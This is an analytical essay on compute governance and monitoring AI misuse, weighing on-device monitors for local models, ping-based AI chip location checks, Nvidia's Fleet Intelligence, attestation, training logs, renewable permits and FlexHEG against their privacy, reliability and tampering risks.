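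SafetyCore and Recall angered people even though neither reported anything to anyone, which points to a second objection, about control. Google installed SafetyCore without clearly asking, and Microsoft planned to turn Recall on by default. Microsoft was able to release Recall partly because it let owners refuse it. The Internet Society distinguishes forms of scanning by whether the user consents, whether the user can see it happening, and who receives the result. It also observes that a detector people can turn off is unlikely to be much use to the police. This is a serious problem for monitoring AI misuse, because letting owners refuse a check makes it acceptable to most of them but also lets the dangerous ones avoid it.

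### Reports from a local AI model

As of early December 2026, no government or major AI company appears to have proposed that people's own computers should report their use of local AI models. The closest plan is OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, which is for business customers who use OpenAI's models. Politicians could plausibly call for mandatory reporting on local models if a killer turned out to have planned an attack with one on a laptop.

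Such a monitor would have a harder task than Apple's scanner because, like the classifiers on company servers, it would have to judge meaning and intent with no list to match against. Ofcom's latest decisions suggest that tools for this are far from dependable. Martin reports that in November Ofcom dropped a plan to make platforms detect fraud automatically, because it had "a high degree of confidence" only in tools that detect images of child abuse. Detecting fraud on a platform is arguably easier than judging a private conversation with an AI model, since a platform can compare many accounts and learn from victims' complaints.

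A monitor on one laptop has data only from that laptop, so it couldn't have found the spam network that Anthropic discovered with Clio, in which no single conversation broke the rules. It could look for a pattern in one person's chats over several weeks, but only by keeping a record of them. That record would attract thieves for the same reason Recall's screenshots would, and unlike the screenshots, it would be something the owner couldn't delete.

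Human review also creates a difficulty, because a "limited signal" protects privacy only if someone can act on it without asking to see more. In the earlier example of a billion conversations, two automated checks left about 10,000 innocent conversations and 810 dangerous ones, and human readers then removed nearly all the innocent ones. Both automated checks could run on people's laptops, but the readers work somewhere else, so the laptops would have to send them the private text of about 12 innocent conversations for every dangerous one. If the laptops sent only a warning, the police would receive 10,810 names and have no good way to tell which were the 810.

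All this depends on the monitor running, and a laptop's owner can run the model in a program that doesn't have one. Developers often train open-weight models to refuse dangerous requests, which blocks the requests without reporting them, but other people have already published versions with the refusals removed. A voluntary monitor would therefore mostly cover people who have nothing to hide or haven't thought to avoid it.

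To make the monitor compulsory, a government would have to stop ordinary computers from running unapproved AI software. This would be easier on devices where the manufacturer builds in one AI service and doesn't let users replace it. But NCC Group warns that such closed designs leave customers dependent on the manufacturer's security, and that an attacker who breaks into a widely used platform can expose many people's data at once. The monitor would give attackers one more target. A ban on unapproved software would also affect researchers and hobbyists, while people with older computers could keep using models they had already downloaded.

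Even a compulsory monitor might send unreliable reports. The Internet Society warns that attackers could suppress alerts from a scanned device or send false ones, which would waste investigators' time and might implicate innocent people. A government could trust the reports more if the hardware signed them and the owner couldn't tamper with the software that produced them. Building this into every laptop would be drastic. Building it into the specialised chips that train and run the largest AI models is easier to consider, because those chips are mostly in data centres and have far fewer owners.

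## Checking where an AI chip is

Location is the simplest thing for an outsider to check about one of these chips. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have moved large numbers there anyway. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smuggled chips with the computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s had reached China by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total.

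Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of these, so direct evidence supports the bottom of the range. The rest depends on how much smuggling investigators miss. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) cites another estimate of more than 450,000 chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025, which counts chips rather than computing power.

Diversion cases vary widely in size. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, identified 50 diverted shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth a total of about $13.4 million. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 chips worth $300 million reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company in six months. A chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before anyone switches it on, and it could be diverted at each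 sale.

*US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* (Crouse, 2025) reports that US authorities have sometimes hidden tracking devices in the packaging of selected shipments, and even inside servers. This resembles the targeted searches of messages that the European Parliament wants. Location verification is closer to client-side scanning in that it would check every chip of a given type, whoever owns it.

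### How a timed reply limits the distance

Ping-based location verification works out the farthest a chip could be from a known server by timing the chip's signed reply to a message. The chip holds a secret key in its hardware, and the server holds the matching public key, which lets it check the chip's signatures but not produce them. A check has four steps.

1. The server picks a new random number, sends it to the chip and starts a clock.
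2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends the result back.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature.
4. The server converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The random number has to be new so that nobody can prepare the reply in advance. The signature shows that the reply came from this chip and not from another machine closer to the server.

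If the round trip takes time t and signals travel at speed v, the chip's distance d satisfies

d ≤ v × t / 2.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200,000 km per second, and the message has to travel both ways, so a reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 200,000 × 0.01 / 2 = 1,000 km away. It may be much closer, because cables rarely run straight, network equipment adds delay, and the chip needs time to sign. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the limit. A cautious verifier would allow for signals that travel through air or space at nearly 300,000 km per second, which raises the limit for 10 milliseconds to 1,500 km.

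For some export controls, even a loose limit on a chip's distance is enough. The island of Hainan, the nearest large part of China to Singapore, is almost 2,000 km away. If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland, even on the cautious assumption. Ruling out China is much harder for chips in Vietnam, because Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border and a server there would need a reply in little more than a millisecond.

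Using several servers can narrow the area. Suppose two servers are 1,500 km apart and each gets a reply after 8 milliseconds. The chip must then be within 800 km of both. A circle of that radius around either server covers about two million square kilometres, but the two circles overlap only in a lens about 100 km across and 560 km long. The lens covers roughly 37,000 square kilometres, a little less than Switzerland. A third server to one side could shrink this area further.

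Many systems narrow the possible area by assuming typical network speeds instead of the fastest possible one. The blog post *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* gives an example with a realistic delay of 0.03 milliseconds per kilometre, so a 6-millisecond reply puts the chip within 100 km. The physical limit for the same reply is 600 km. The smaller figure is more useful, but it is an estimate and will be wrong whenever a connection is faster than usual.

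*Location Verification for AI Chips*, an earlier study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, puts the precision of delay-based methods at about 10 km to 1,000 km. It separates two tasks that politicians tend to confuse. Finding a chip anywhere in the world is difficult and raises several unsolved problems, while showing that a chip is not in a restricted country is easier. IAPS thinks chipmakers should probably add the easier check as soon as possible. That check also reveals less about where the chip is, since the regulator needs only a yes or no.

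### When an honest owner can't prove it

Network trouble can only delay a chip's reply. Congestion might make it impossible to rule out that a chip in Singapore is in Hainan, but it can't create false proof that a chip is in Singapore when it is really in Hainan. So an ordinary error leaves an honest owner without proof of the chip's location, whereas an error in Apple's scanner would have produced a false match with an illegal image.

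The location check is reliable only if the secret key stays in the chip, the servers are honest and the verifier uses the true maximum signal speed. IAPS accepts that moderately or highly advanced adversaries could still manipulate the results, but expects the check to dissuade most others from trying.

Sending more pings reduces the chance of wrongly flagging an owner, because one fast reply is enough to clear them and the server can ignore the slow ones. With Apple's scanner, each additional photo increased the chance of a false match. If a busy network makes 20% of replies too slow, the chance that ten replies are all too slow is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million.

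As with Apple's threshold, that figure depends on the errors being independent. Chips in a data centre whose only cable takes a long detour will fail all ten pings, and chips in a secure facility with no internet connection can't answer at all. The owners of such chips need another way to prove where the chips are.

Failed checks would still be much better leads than flagged chats. Suppose exporters have sold a million chips abroad and smugglers have diverted 1% of them, or 10,000. If all the diverted chips fail the check, along with 2% of the honest ones, investigators get 29,800 failures, and about one in three is a real diversion. In the earlier chatbot example, only one flag in 1,100 was right. The difference comes mostly from how common the offence is, since Epoch AI's estimates imply that smuggling is far more common than planning a murder with a chatbot. The failures also come in groups,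 which makes them easier to investigate. If the honest chips that failed are in data centres with 1,000 chips each, about 20 visits would clear them all.

IAPS lists several possible responses when a chip fails a location check. A regulator could send investigators, or look for stolen chips that are still in use. The chip could also slow its connections to other chips until its owner explained the failure, or stop working altogether, much as many printers reject cartridges from another region.

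Automatic shutdown seems a bad response to a failed check, because a damaged cable would then cause an outage for every business that depended on the data centre, even though the owner had done nothing wrong. A failed check ought to lead to more pings, then a question to the owner, then an inspection, with penalties only after someone has confirmed that the chip is missing. Not responding has to count as a failure too, or smugglers would have no reason to answer. IAPS lists chips that have stopped reporting among those regulators should investigate.

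This would still burden honest owners. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the resources of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls, as extremely constrained. If BIS took months to inspect a site, an owner under suspicion might lose a licence for new chips in the meantime. But the serial numbers an inspector sees in a server room are less private than the copies of family photos that Apple's reviewers would have seen.

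### CSET's case for pings and inspections

In September 2026 CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, published the most thorough comparison of ways to track chips, *Tracking AI Chips* by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. Roughly, they judged each method on whether an outsider can confirm the result (verifiability), whether the result is precise enough (accuracy), whether it is hard to fake (security) and whether the check is practical to run repeatedly (repeatability).

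Of the methods assessed for locating a chip, only pings and physical inspections passed. The rejected methods were video inspections, inspections by post, inventory software, satellite positioning and locating a chip by the networks it connects to. Feldgoise told Tavenner that all of these fell short on security and that some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy. Satellite positioning is accurate to within a few metres, but IAPS notes that someone can fake it for about $200, and the signal may not reach the inside of a data centre.

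The CSET team simulated more than ten million scenarios and calculated how many diverted chips each method would find per dollar. Inspections never found more than pings. The result therefore doesn't depend on one guess about prices or smuggling rates, though it still depends on how the model represents smugglers and inspectors. The advantage of pings makes sense because a server can ping another thousand chips almost for free, while an inspector has to travel to them.

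CSET wants both location pings and physical inspections. A ping can show that a chip isn't where it should be, but someone has to go and find out why. Inspections can also be used for owners who stay offline or whose networks are too slow for pings.

IAPS estimated that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET was less optimistic, calling the cost "feasible but non-trivial". At the prices in the Russian deal, $1 million would buy about 27 chips. Even if the system cost a hundred times IAPS's estimate, that would be no more than the price of about 2,700 chips, so the expense is a weak argument against trying it. It is harder to tell whether the system would catch enough smugglers. Feldgoise said that the added costs for smugglers might deter some of them, but that nobody can know how many.

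CSET thinks the shortcomings of location verification have received too little attention. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), drawing on a Tech Times report about CSET's work, gives the accuracy as about 20 miles at best, which corresponds to a third of a millisecond of round-trip time. That isn't precise enough to tell apart two data centres in one city, so a smuggler could move chips across town and still pass the check.

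A more serious shortcoming is that a ping doesn't show who is using the chip. A company in Shanghai can rent time on a chip in Malaysia over the internet for years, and pings will correctly place the chip in Malaysia. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* bases its case largely on this problem. A chip in Singapore might be running cloud services for an American company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China, and its location would be the same either way.

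That objection is correct, but it means only that location checks can't enforce every rule. They can still expose smuggling in which the chip itself crosses a border, and Epoch AI's figures suggest there is a lot of it. Tech Policy Press also argues that people could defeat simple pings fairly easily. This is a fair criticism of a system that trusts a chip's internet address, but a much weaker one of a system that uses signed, timed replies, because interference that only adds delay makes the chip look farther away.

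The article also warns that any tracking system would become a target for attackers. The danger depends on the design. IAPS expects that pings would probably need no new hardware. Nellis and Martina report in *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* that, according to software experts, Nvidia could add location checks without weakening its products' security, although Chinese officials have questioned the company about backdoors. Attackers would be more tempted by the records than by the chips, because a database of where every advanced chip is and who owns it would show a foreign intelligence service or a competitor how much computing power each company has.

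Somebody has to keep that database, because a server can report that a chip is in the wrong place only if it has a record of where the chip should be. CSET recommends making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several changes of owner. That body could be BIS, the chip's designer or a trusted third party. CNAS (2025) recommends requiring companies to notify BIS when they export, re-export or transfer ownership of controlled chips, which would provide some of the information.

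CSET prefers that a third party certified by BIS run the servers that send the pings and collect the results. A chipmaker that discovers smuggling may lose a customer and embarrass itself, so it has some incentive not to look hard. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Chip Security Act, sees an advantage in leaving the data with companies, because they would contact the government only when they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. CSET's arrangement could offer the same privacy if the certification limited what the third party could pass on. It would also separate the people who run the check from those who profit from the sales. Apple's design lacked this separation because it left Apple to enforce the list rules.

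CSET would let companies choose their own methods during a testing period, rather than have the government impose pings at once. BIS could then require whichever method worked best or keep the flexible rule. That is sensible given how little public testing there has been. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia didn't respond to questions about his account. By then it was offering customers a tool that could indicate which country their chips were in.

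### What Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence collects

Nvidia presented the tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 as an optional service to help data-centre operators keep their GPUs running. GPUs are graphics processors, the type of chip that does most AI work. A small program on each server collects information and sends it to Nvidia, which displays it to the customer and warns of faults. Nvidia says the program can't change the machine's settings, and it has published the source code so that customers can check what the program collects.

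Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists the items one by one. They come from the whole server as well as the chip.

| Kind of data | What the program sends | What someone could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Serial numbers and identification codes for the GPUs, server and disks | Which chip this is, and whether it has moved to another server |
| Network | The server's name, its private and public internet addresses, and the hardware addresses of its network cards | Roughly where the server is, and perhaps who runs it |
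| Equipment | Models of the GPU and main processor, amount of memory, and size and used space of the disks | How powerful the server is |
| Software | Versions of the operating system, drivers, chip firmware and related programs, and the time of the last restart | Whether the server has known security flaws |
| Health | Temperatures, clock speeds, slowdowns, and memory and connection errors | Which parts are failing |
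| Activity | Power and energy use, memory in use, how busy each kind of circuit is, and how much data moves between chips | How hard the chip is working, and some clues about the type of work |

The list includes no prompts, answers, model files, names of users or locations. According to PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, which cites Reuters, Nvidia instead estimates a GPU's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers, and the result is about as accurate as an estimate from an internet address.

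Apple's staff would have seen no pictures from most accounts, though any they did see would have been private. Nvidia continuously receives readable data from every enrolled server, with no threshold and no need for suspicion, but the data describes machines. The servers usually belong to companies, which stand to lose commercial secrecy.

Customers can also check more than an iPhone owner could have, because they can save a readable sample of what the program sends. They still can't see what Nvidia does with the data.

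In less than a year, Fleet Intelligence went from an optional maintenance service to part of export enforcement. *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* (Tom's Hardware, 6 November 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that cloud companies in the region now had to register with the service to become official Nvidia partners. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require the software for all non-US "neoclouds", companies that rent out AI chips, so that they could verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits.

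Apple's critics predicted this kind of scope expansion, and it needed no new hardware. Nvidia did announce the change, and it had confirmed in 2025 that the tool could indicate a chip's country. Many governments would also defend the new purpose. But a business that installed the program in the spring to watch for overheating may now be using it to satisfy American auditors. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia hasn't said whether BIS will receive the data outside audits, when the requirement starts or what happens to companies that refuse.

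Some owners will accept location checks if that gets them chips. Dylan Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, quotes Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American company with a base in Malaysia. Rudometkin said that if promising to use Nvidia's software would help win approval for sales there, "by all means, we're going to do it". He fears that new American licensing rules for Malaysia and four other countries could end up "vilifying an entire region", and said that honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced another layer of compliance. Reliable location checks could help such customers if governments let a good record replace some of the paperwork.

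Fleet Intelligence is so far a rather weak way to catch smugglers. It covers just over 100,000 GPUs, fewer than the low end of Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled H100-equivalents. Its signed reports work only on Nvidia's two newest chip families, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Smugglers have no reason to install it, and any voluntary monitor on a laptop would have the same problem. The requirement for neoclouds helps because Nvidia knows which companies bought chips from it and can notice when some of those chips never appear. It helps less with chips that have passed through several resellers or shell companies.

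The activity data may reveal more than the location. Thousands of GPUs that draw full power for weeks and constantly exchange data are probably training a large model, while chips that are busy by day and quiet at night are more likely to be handling customer requests. An analyst at Nvidia could use these patterns to make a decent guess about a customer's plans without reading anyone's conversations. Regulators would need firmer evidence of what the chips were doing to enforce rules about AI training.

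## Checking or limiting what an AI chip computes

Rules about AI training often depend on how much computation a developer used. The EU's AI Act, for example, puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, so 1,000 of them would reach that limit after about four months at full speed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the EU, the United States and Britain all lack an independent technical way to check the totals developers report. Power readings like those in Fleet Intelligence could show that a large job was running, but not how many operations went into which model.

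Four published proposals would get better evidence from the chips, or have the chips enforce the rules.

| Proposal | What goes in | What outsiders learn | Who can change the rule | What an error costs an honest owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The chip's identity and a record of its firmware and software | Which chip and software are running, and perhaps how much work the chip has done | The chipmaker, which signs the firmware, and whoever decides which versions are acceptable | A failed check that the owner has to explain |
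| Training logs | Hashes of the model in the chip's memory, and the owner's training records | Whether the records are genuine and the training followed the rules | The parties to the agreement, with the chipmaker's help | An investigation, and perhaps a false accusation of cheating |
| Renewable permits | A signed allowance of work for one chip | Which chips the owner wants to run, and anything else the application form asks | The regulator, by refusing renewals, and the chipmaker | A chip that stops or slows down |
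| FlexHEG, a sealed unit | Everything that enters or leaves the chip | As little as one yes-or-no answer | Anyone from the owner to a group of governments, depending on the set-up | A blocked job or, in the strictest version, a ruined chip |

### Signed reports of the software running

Attestation in an AI chip starts in the factory, where Nvidia fuses a secret key into each H100. When the chip starts up, it checks that Nvidia has signed its firmware. It can then sign a report of its state, which a verifier can compare with a list of approved versions.

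A regulator can learn little from the software version alone, since the same firmware can run a weather forecast or train a chatbot. O'Gara and colleagues therefore describe adding a signed count of the chip's work, such as its clock cycles. H100s already have counters for operations and memory traffic, but Nvidia built them to help customers find faults. Customers can reset these counters, so a regulator would need one that the chip's owner can't reset.

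A trusted execution environment could go further by running an auditor's secret test on a developer's secret model and releasing only the score. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) report in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that engineers have already built a prototype of this. The largest training runs, which use thousands of chips, are much harder to cover. In April 2026 Ansari reported that the protected mode on AI chips didn't yet support jobs spread over several chips.

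Attestation errors are fairly easy to fix. If a chip fails attestation because its firmware is out of date, the owner can update the firmware and try again. The chipmaker has more power over attestation than the owner does, because it signs the firmware and so can change what the chip measures.

### Shavit's logs of a training run

Attestation shows a chip's current state, but an inspector may want to know what the chip did last month. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed a way to find out. (Chinchilla was a Google DeepMind language model.) A model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and a large model's weights are spread over many chips. The scheme has five steps.

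1. At random moments, about once every ten days in Shavit's example, the firmware briefly pauses the chip and copies its share of the weights to the owner's storage. It also logs a cryptographic hash of the copy.
2. The owner keeps a transcript of the training, which contains the data in order, the settings and saved versions of the model. Inspectors get only hashes of the transcript.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, confirm their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the logged hashes.
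4. The owner loads the real transcript onto a computer cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. Software checks the transcript against the hashes, repeats a few short stretches of the training and compares the results.
5. The software tests whether the training broke a rule and reports the answer. The inspectors never see the data or the model.

Inspectors would need to examine surprisingly few chips. Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips and secretly uses 1,000 of them for a month on a forbidden training run. With one log every ten days on average, about 95% of those 1,000 chips will have logged something during the month, so a share q of about 0.95% of all the company's chips hold evidence. If inspectors examine n chips, the chance that they miss all the evidence is

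(1 − q)^n.

A 90% chance of catching the company requires a sample of about 240. If the run used only 100 chips, the sample would have to be about 2,400.

Shavit estimated that roughly 232 inspectors could monitor ten million chips worldwide for training runs of about 10^25 operations. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million chips now, which would roughly double the number of inspectors needed.

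This calculation is more reliable than Apple's one-in-a-trillion estimate, because Apple had to assume that false matches were independent, while inspectors can make their choices independent by drawing chips at random. But they can draw only from chips they know about, so the scheme needs a complete register of chips and their owners.

The fourth step is the weak one. Small differences in how hardware does arithmetic mean that repeating a stretch of training never gives exactly the same weights. If W is the set of weights in the transcript and W′ is the set from the repeat, the software can only check that they are close:

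‖W − W′‖ < ε.

Honest companies will fail the check if the permitted difference ε is too small, and a false transcript may pass if it is too large. Researchers have already fooled earlier checks of this kind, and Shavit leaves finding a provably secure one to future work. A wrong result could have serious consequences, because a company that failed would look as though it had forged its records, perhaps in breach of a treaty.

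### Exact hashes and guesses about purpose

Shavit's logs only have to identify exact data, so they can use cryptographic hashes and avoid NeuralHash's collision problem. Finding two inputs with the same modern 256-bit hash should take about 2^128 attempts, or 3 × 10^38, and nobody knows a practical shortcut. A company therefore can't hand over a harmless model in place of the one its chips logged, and an attacker can't make innocent data that matches the hash of a forbidden model.

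The logged hashes are also harder to reverse than PhotoDNA's, some of which researchers have turned back into recognisable pictures. Someone trying to learn a model's weights from a hash would have to guess millions of numbers correctly.

Cryptographic hashes can still become insecure over time, and researchers have broken several older ones. Ansari notes that replacing cryptography built into hardware can mean replacing the hardware.

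A matching hash proves only that two pieces of data are identical, but most of the questions regulators care about concern a computation's purpose. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues give the example of a chip searching software for security flaws. The computation may be the same whether the user means to repair the flaws or exploit them.

There is no exact test even for the simpler question of whether a chip is training an AI model at all. Shavit found no simple way to tell training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, and concluded that some chips would have to be exempt from logging for now. If the exemption depends on the owner's word, owners could avoid logging by lying. If it depends on a classifier that guesses from power use and network traffic, classifier errors are again a problem.

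Ansari reports that such classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. Suppose a cloud company runs 10,000 large jobs a month, and 100 of them are training runs that customers should have reported. A classifier that catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would produce 95 true flags and 495 false ones, so only about one flag in six would be right.

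That is far better than the one in 1,100 in the chatbot example, and a cloud company could ask 590 customers what they were doing. But some would have to disclose confidential research to clear themselves. The 95% figure also comes from cooperative customers, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers on people who disguise their work. Ansari found no published false positive rate for detecting training from power use.

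### Permits that run out

A system of renewable permits avoids the problem of purpose by checking only whether a chip has permission to work. Researchers call this offline licensing, because the chip needs no internet connection. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) sets out a minimal design. A permit is a small file containing the chip's identity, a serial number for the permit, an allowance of clock cycles and the regulator's signature. Petrie's example allows 10^15 cycles, which would last about a week on a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second.

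The chip checks that the permit has a genuine signature, is meant for this chip and has not been used before. It then counts down the allowance as it works, and stops at zero until the owner supplies another permit. The regulator only needs to know which chips the owner wants to run, though it could also ask who owns them, where they are and what they are for.

A command to stop would be simpler than an expiring permit, but the owner controls what reaches the chip and could block the command, as Petrie, Aarne and colleagues explain. Blocking messages doesn't help once a permit has run out.

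The same logic means that a regulator could halt a hospital's chips by accident if it lost an application or had a server failure. Petrie suggests letting chips store several permits, so that a short delay doesn't stop them. But a regulator that needed to stop a chip with a month's supply of permits would have to wait a month. In the minimal design, the owner also loses whatever is left of a permit when the chip powers off. RAND, an American research organisation, described a gentler version in which an unlicensed chip drops to 1% of its normal performance, though for most businesses that would be almost as bad as stopping.

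Anyone who stole the regulator's signing key could issue permits to anyone. Petrie therefore suggests that several regulators should sign each permit, perhaps two thirds of an approved group. With nine regulators, six would have to agree before a chip could run, which protects against one reckless or corrupt member. But any four could then stop every chip by refusing to sign. If one signature were enough, stopping a chip would take all nine, but a single member could license anybody. Requiring more signatures therefore makes it harder to license dangerous training but easier to shut chips down.

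The chipmaker could also give the power over permits to someone else through a firmware update. A chip recognises its regulator by a public key stored in the firmware, which the chipmaker signs.

### A sealed unit that checks the rules locally

FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees) is the most ambitious of the four. David Dalrymple had the idea, and he, Petrie, Aarne and other colleagues developed it in a report for ARIA, a British government research agency. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second processor, called the guarantee processor. Everything entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through this processor.

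The guarantee processors keep signed receipts. If three chips contribute X, Y and Z operations to part of a model, their receipts combine into one for X + Y + Z. By the end of training, the receipts add up to a total for the whole model. The owner can then prove that the total was below 10^25 operations without revealing the exact figure, the data or the model.

An owner can use FlexHEG only to prove such claims, but it can also be set to enforce rules. It might then block any training run above a limit, or require a permit for one. Enforcing a rule inside the unit can reveal even less than proving a claim, because nothing has to leave the data centre. But the guarantee processor handles all the chip's traffic, including users' conversations if the chip runs a chatbot. Those users' privacy would depend on what the processor's software does with that access.

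If someone tries to open the enclosure, the unit erases its secret keys. In the strictest version, it also destroys the AI chip by blowing tiny fuses. O'Gara and colleagues warn that even rare false alarms could be a problem in a cluster of thousands of chips. If a data centre has 100,000 sealed chips, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm on any day, it will have one about every ten days. At $37,500 a chip, roughly the price in the Russian smuggling case, the ruined chips would cost about $1.4 million a year, which a data centre worth billions could bear.

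But false alarms could come in groups, as NeuralHash's false matches did. A cooling failure that set off every sensor at once would destroy $3.75 billion worth of chips. Automatic destruction therefore seems reasonable only where losing control of the chips would be worse than destroying them all.

### Time, cost and Heim's caution

Parts of these proposals already exist in commercial products. CNAS notes that some companies sell chips with features they can deactivate remotely, and that others use hardware to confirm that a chip is running only approved software. The complete systems are much less developed. In his April 2026 review, Ansari classed proofs of training, FlexHEG and hardware off-switches as technically plausible but lacking working prototypes.

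Published estimates of the time needed vary with how much hardware has to change.

- In 2024 Petrie thought that a firmware version of permits could have a proof of concept in three months and reach chips within a year. More secure hardware would take two to four years.
- An earlier CNAS report, which Ansari cites, allowed 18 months to four years to develop full on-chip mechanisms and another four years for them to spread widely.
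- Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, estimated that chips with built-in FlexHEG would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace others in the most advanced AI development.

Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, but they estimated that built-in hardware would take until about the end of 2028 at the earliest, even if chipmakers had started when the report came out in April 2025. Units added to existing servers could arrive sooner but would be easier to separate from the chip. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also treats FlexHEG as conceptual and recommends pursuing permits in parallel.

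Nobody has published a reliable price. O'Gara and colleagues think the extra parts may add only a small percentage to the cost of already expensive chips. Petrie and Aarne give rough guesses of how much added cost owners would tolerate: 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% to satisfy a regulation and 20% with strong support from leadership. For a $1 billion data centre, these guesses range from $10 million to $200 million.

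Ansari summarises reasons for caution given by Lennart Heim, a prominent researcher on governing AI through computing power. In 2024 Heim and several colleagues judged detailed checks on a customer's work "currently not possible without directly observing customer code or data." In another paper, he and his co-authors called remote enforcement through hardware "highly speculative". With Markus Anderljung and Haydn Belfield, Heim also warned that intrusive controls could infringe civil liberties, and that centralising control over computing could entrench existing inequalities of power. Better engineering may answer the technical objections, but it would make the concerns about civil liberties and power more pressing, because a control that works gives more power to whoever runs it.

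### Chips held by an unwilling owner

All four proposals rely on a secret key or a meter inside a machine that the owner can take apart. Companies designed trusted execution environments mostly for a different purpose, protecting cloud customers from other customers and the cloud company's staff. CNAS says commercial mechanisms usually aren't built to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. In 2025, researchers reported physical attacks on the trusted execution hardware that attestation relies on.

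Someone who extracts a chip's key can sign false reports, and a verifier who only reads reports can't tell them from true ones. Scanners on suspects' own phones have the same problem.

The usual answer to tampering is to make it visible and have inspectors check for it. Shavit argues that most physical attacks leave damage that would be very hard to hide from an inspector, especially if the chip's packaging is designed to show it. If a company has tampered with 1% of its chips, examining about 460 of them gives inspectors a 90% chance of finding at least one that was tampered with, even if they recognise tampering only half the time.

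Ansari makes a related argument that a government laboratory could alter a few chips, but altering thousands one by one would be prohibitively expensive. The protection therefore needn't be unbreakable, as long as cheating costs more than complying or leaves evidence. This argument is persuasive for counting the operations in a huge training run, where a cheat needs thousands of altered chips. It is less persuasive for limits on how many chips can work together, because O'Gara and colleagues fear that someone could defeat those limits by compromising only a few devices. A flaw in firmware could also affect every chip at once.

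Inspection works only if the chip's owner wants to appear honest. A government that openly breaks an agreement can refuse inspectors, and nobody knows where to send them for a smuggled chip. In those cases, only a permit that expires or a chip that disables itself could still work. Those mechanisms need the most secure hardware and do the most damage when they go wrong.

Plans for AI treaties therefore don't rely on chips alone. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include on-site inspectors, four include checks built into chips and three include renewable permits. Koopmanschap and Barten would keep all relevant chips in monitored buildings, with cameras and separate measurements of power and network traffic. As a last resort, the authorities could cut the power to the building.

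They think the hardest part would be finding undeclared chips. Satellites can reliably spot data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. At full speed, 10,000 H100s would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in 12 days, so a data centre too small to spot could train a model the rules were meant to cover. Older chips are also a problem because they would keep running for years with few or no guarantees, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026).

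### Updates that bring new rules

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues want FlexHEG to accept new rules because AI changes quickly and a fixed limit would soon be out of date. But updates can also add rules that the chip's owner, or the public, never agreed to. A limit on training could become a ban on models that criticise a government. Some of their proposed uses already go beyond counting operations. One would let a powerful model run only with particular safeguards against misuse, which could mean that the chip itself checks users' conversations.

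Dalrymple's original idea defended against this with rules that would restrict all later rules, so that no update could, for example, make chips report to the authorities. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, including Dalrymple, concluded that this is probably not feasible in early versions. Engineers would have to define a "backdoor" or a "kill switch" precisely enough for permanent firmware to recognise one, and get that firmware right the first time. The people who set the rules might also not want to restrict what they could change later.

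The first of their other answers is to publish the design and code so that anyone can look for hidden functions, and to let experts take sample chips apart to confirm that they match the published design. This could work much better than it did for phone scanning, because a limit of 10^25 operations can be made public without harming anyone, unlike a list of abuse images. If every rule has to be public, a government can't easily add a secret one, but a bad rule could still take effect.

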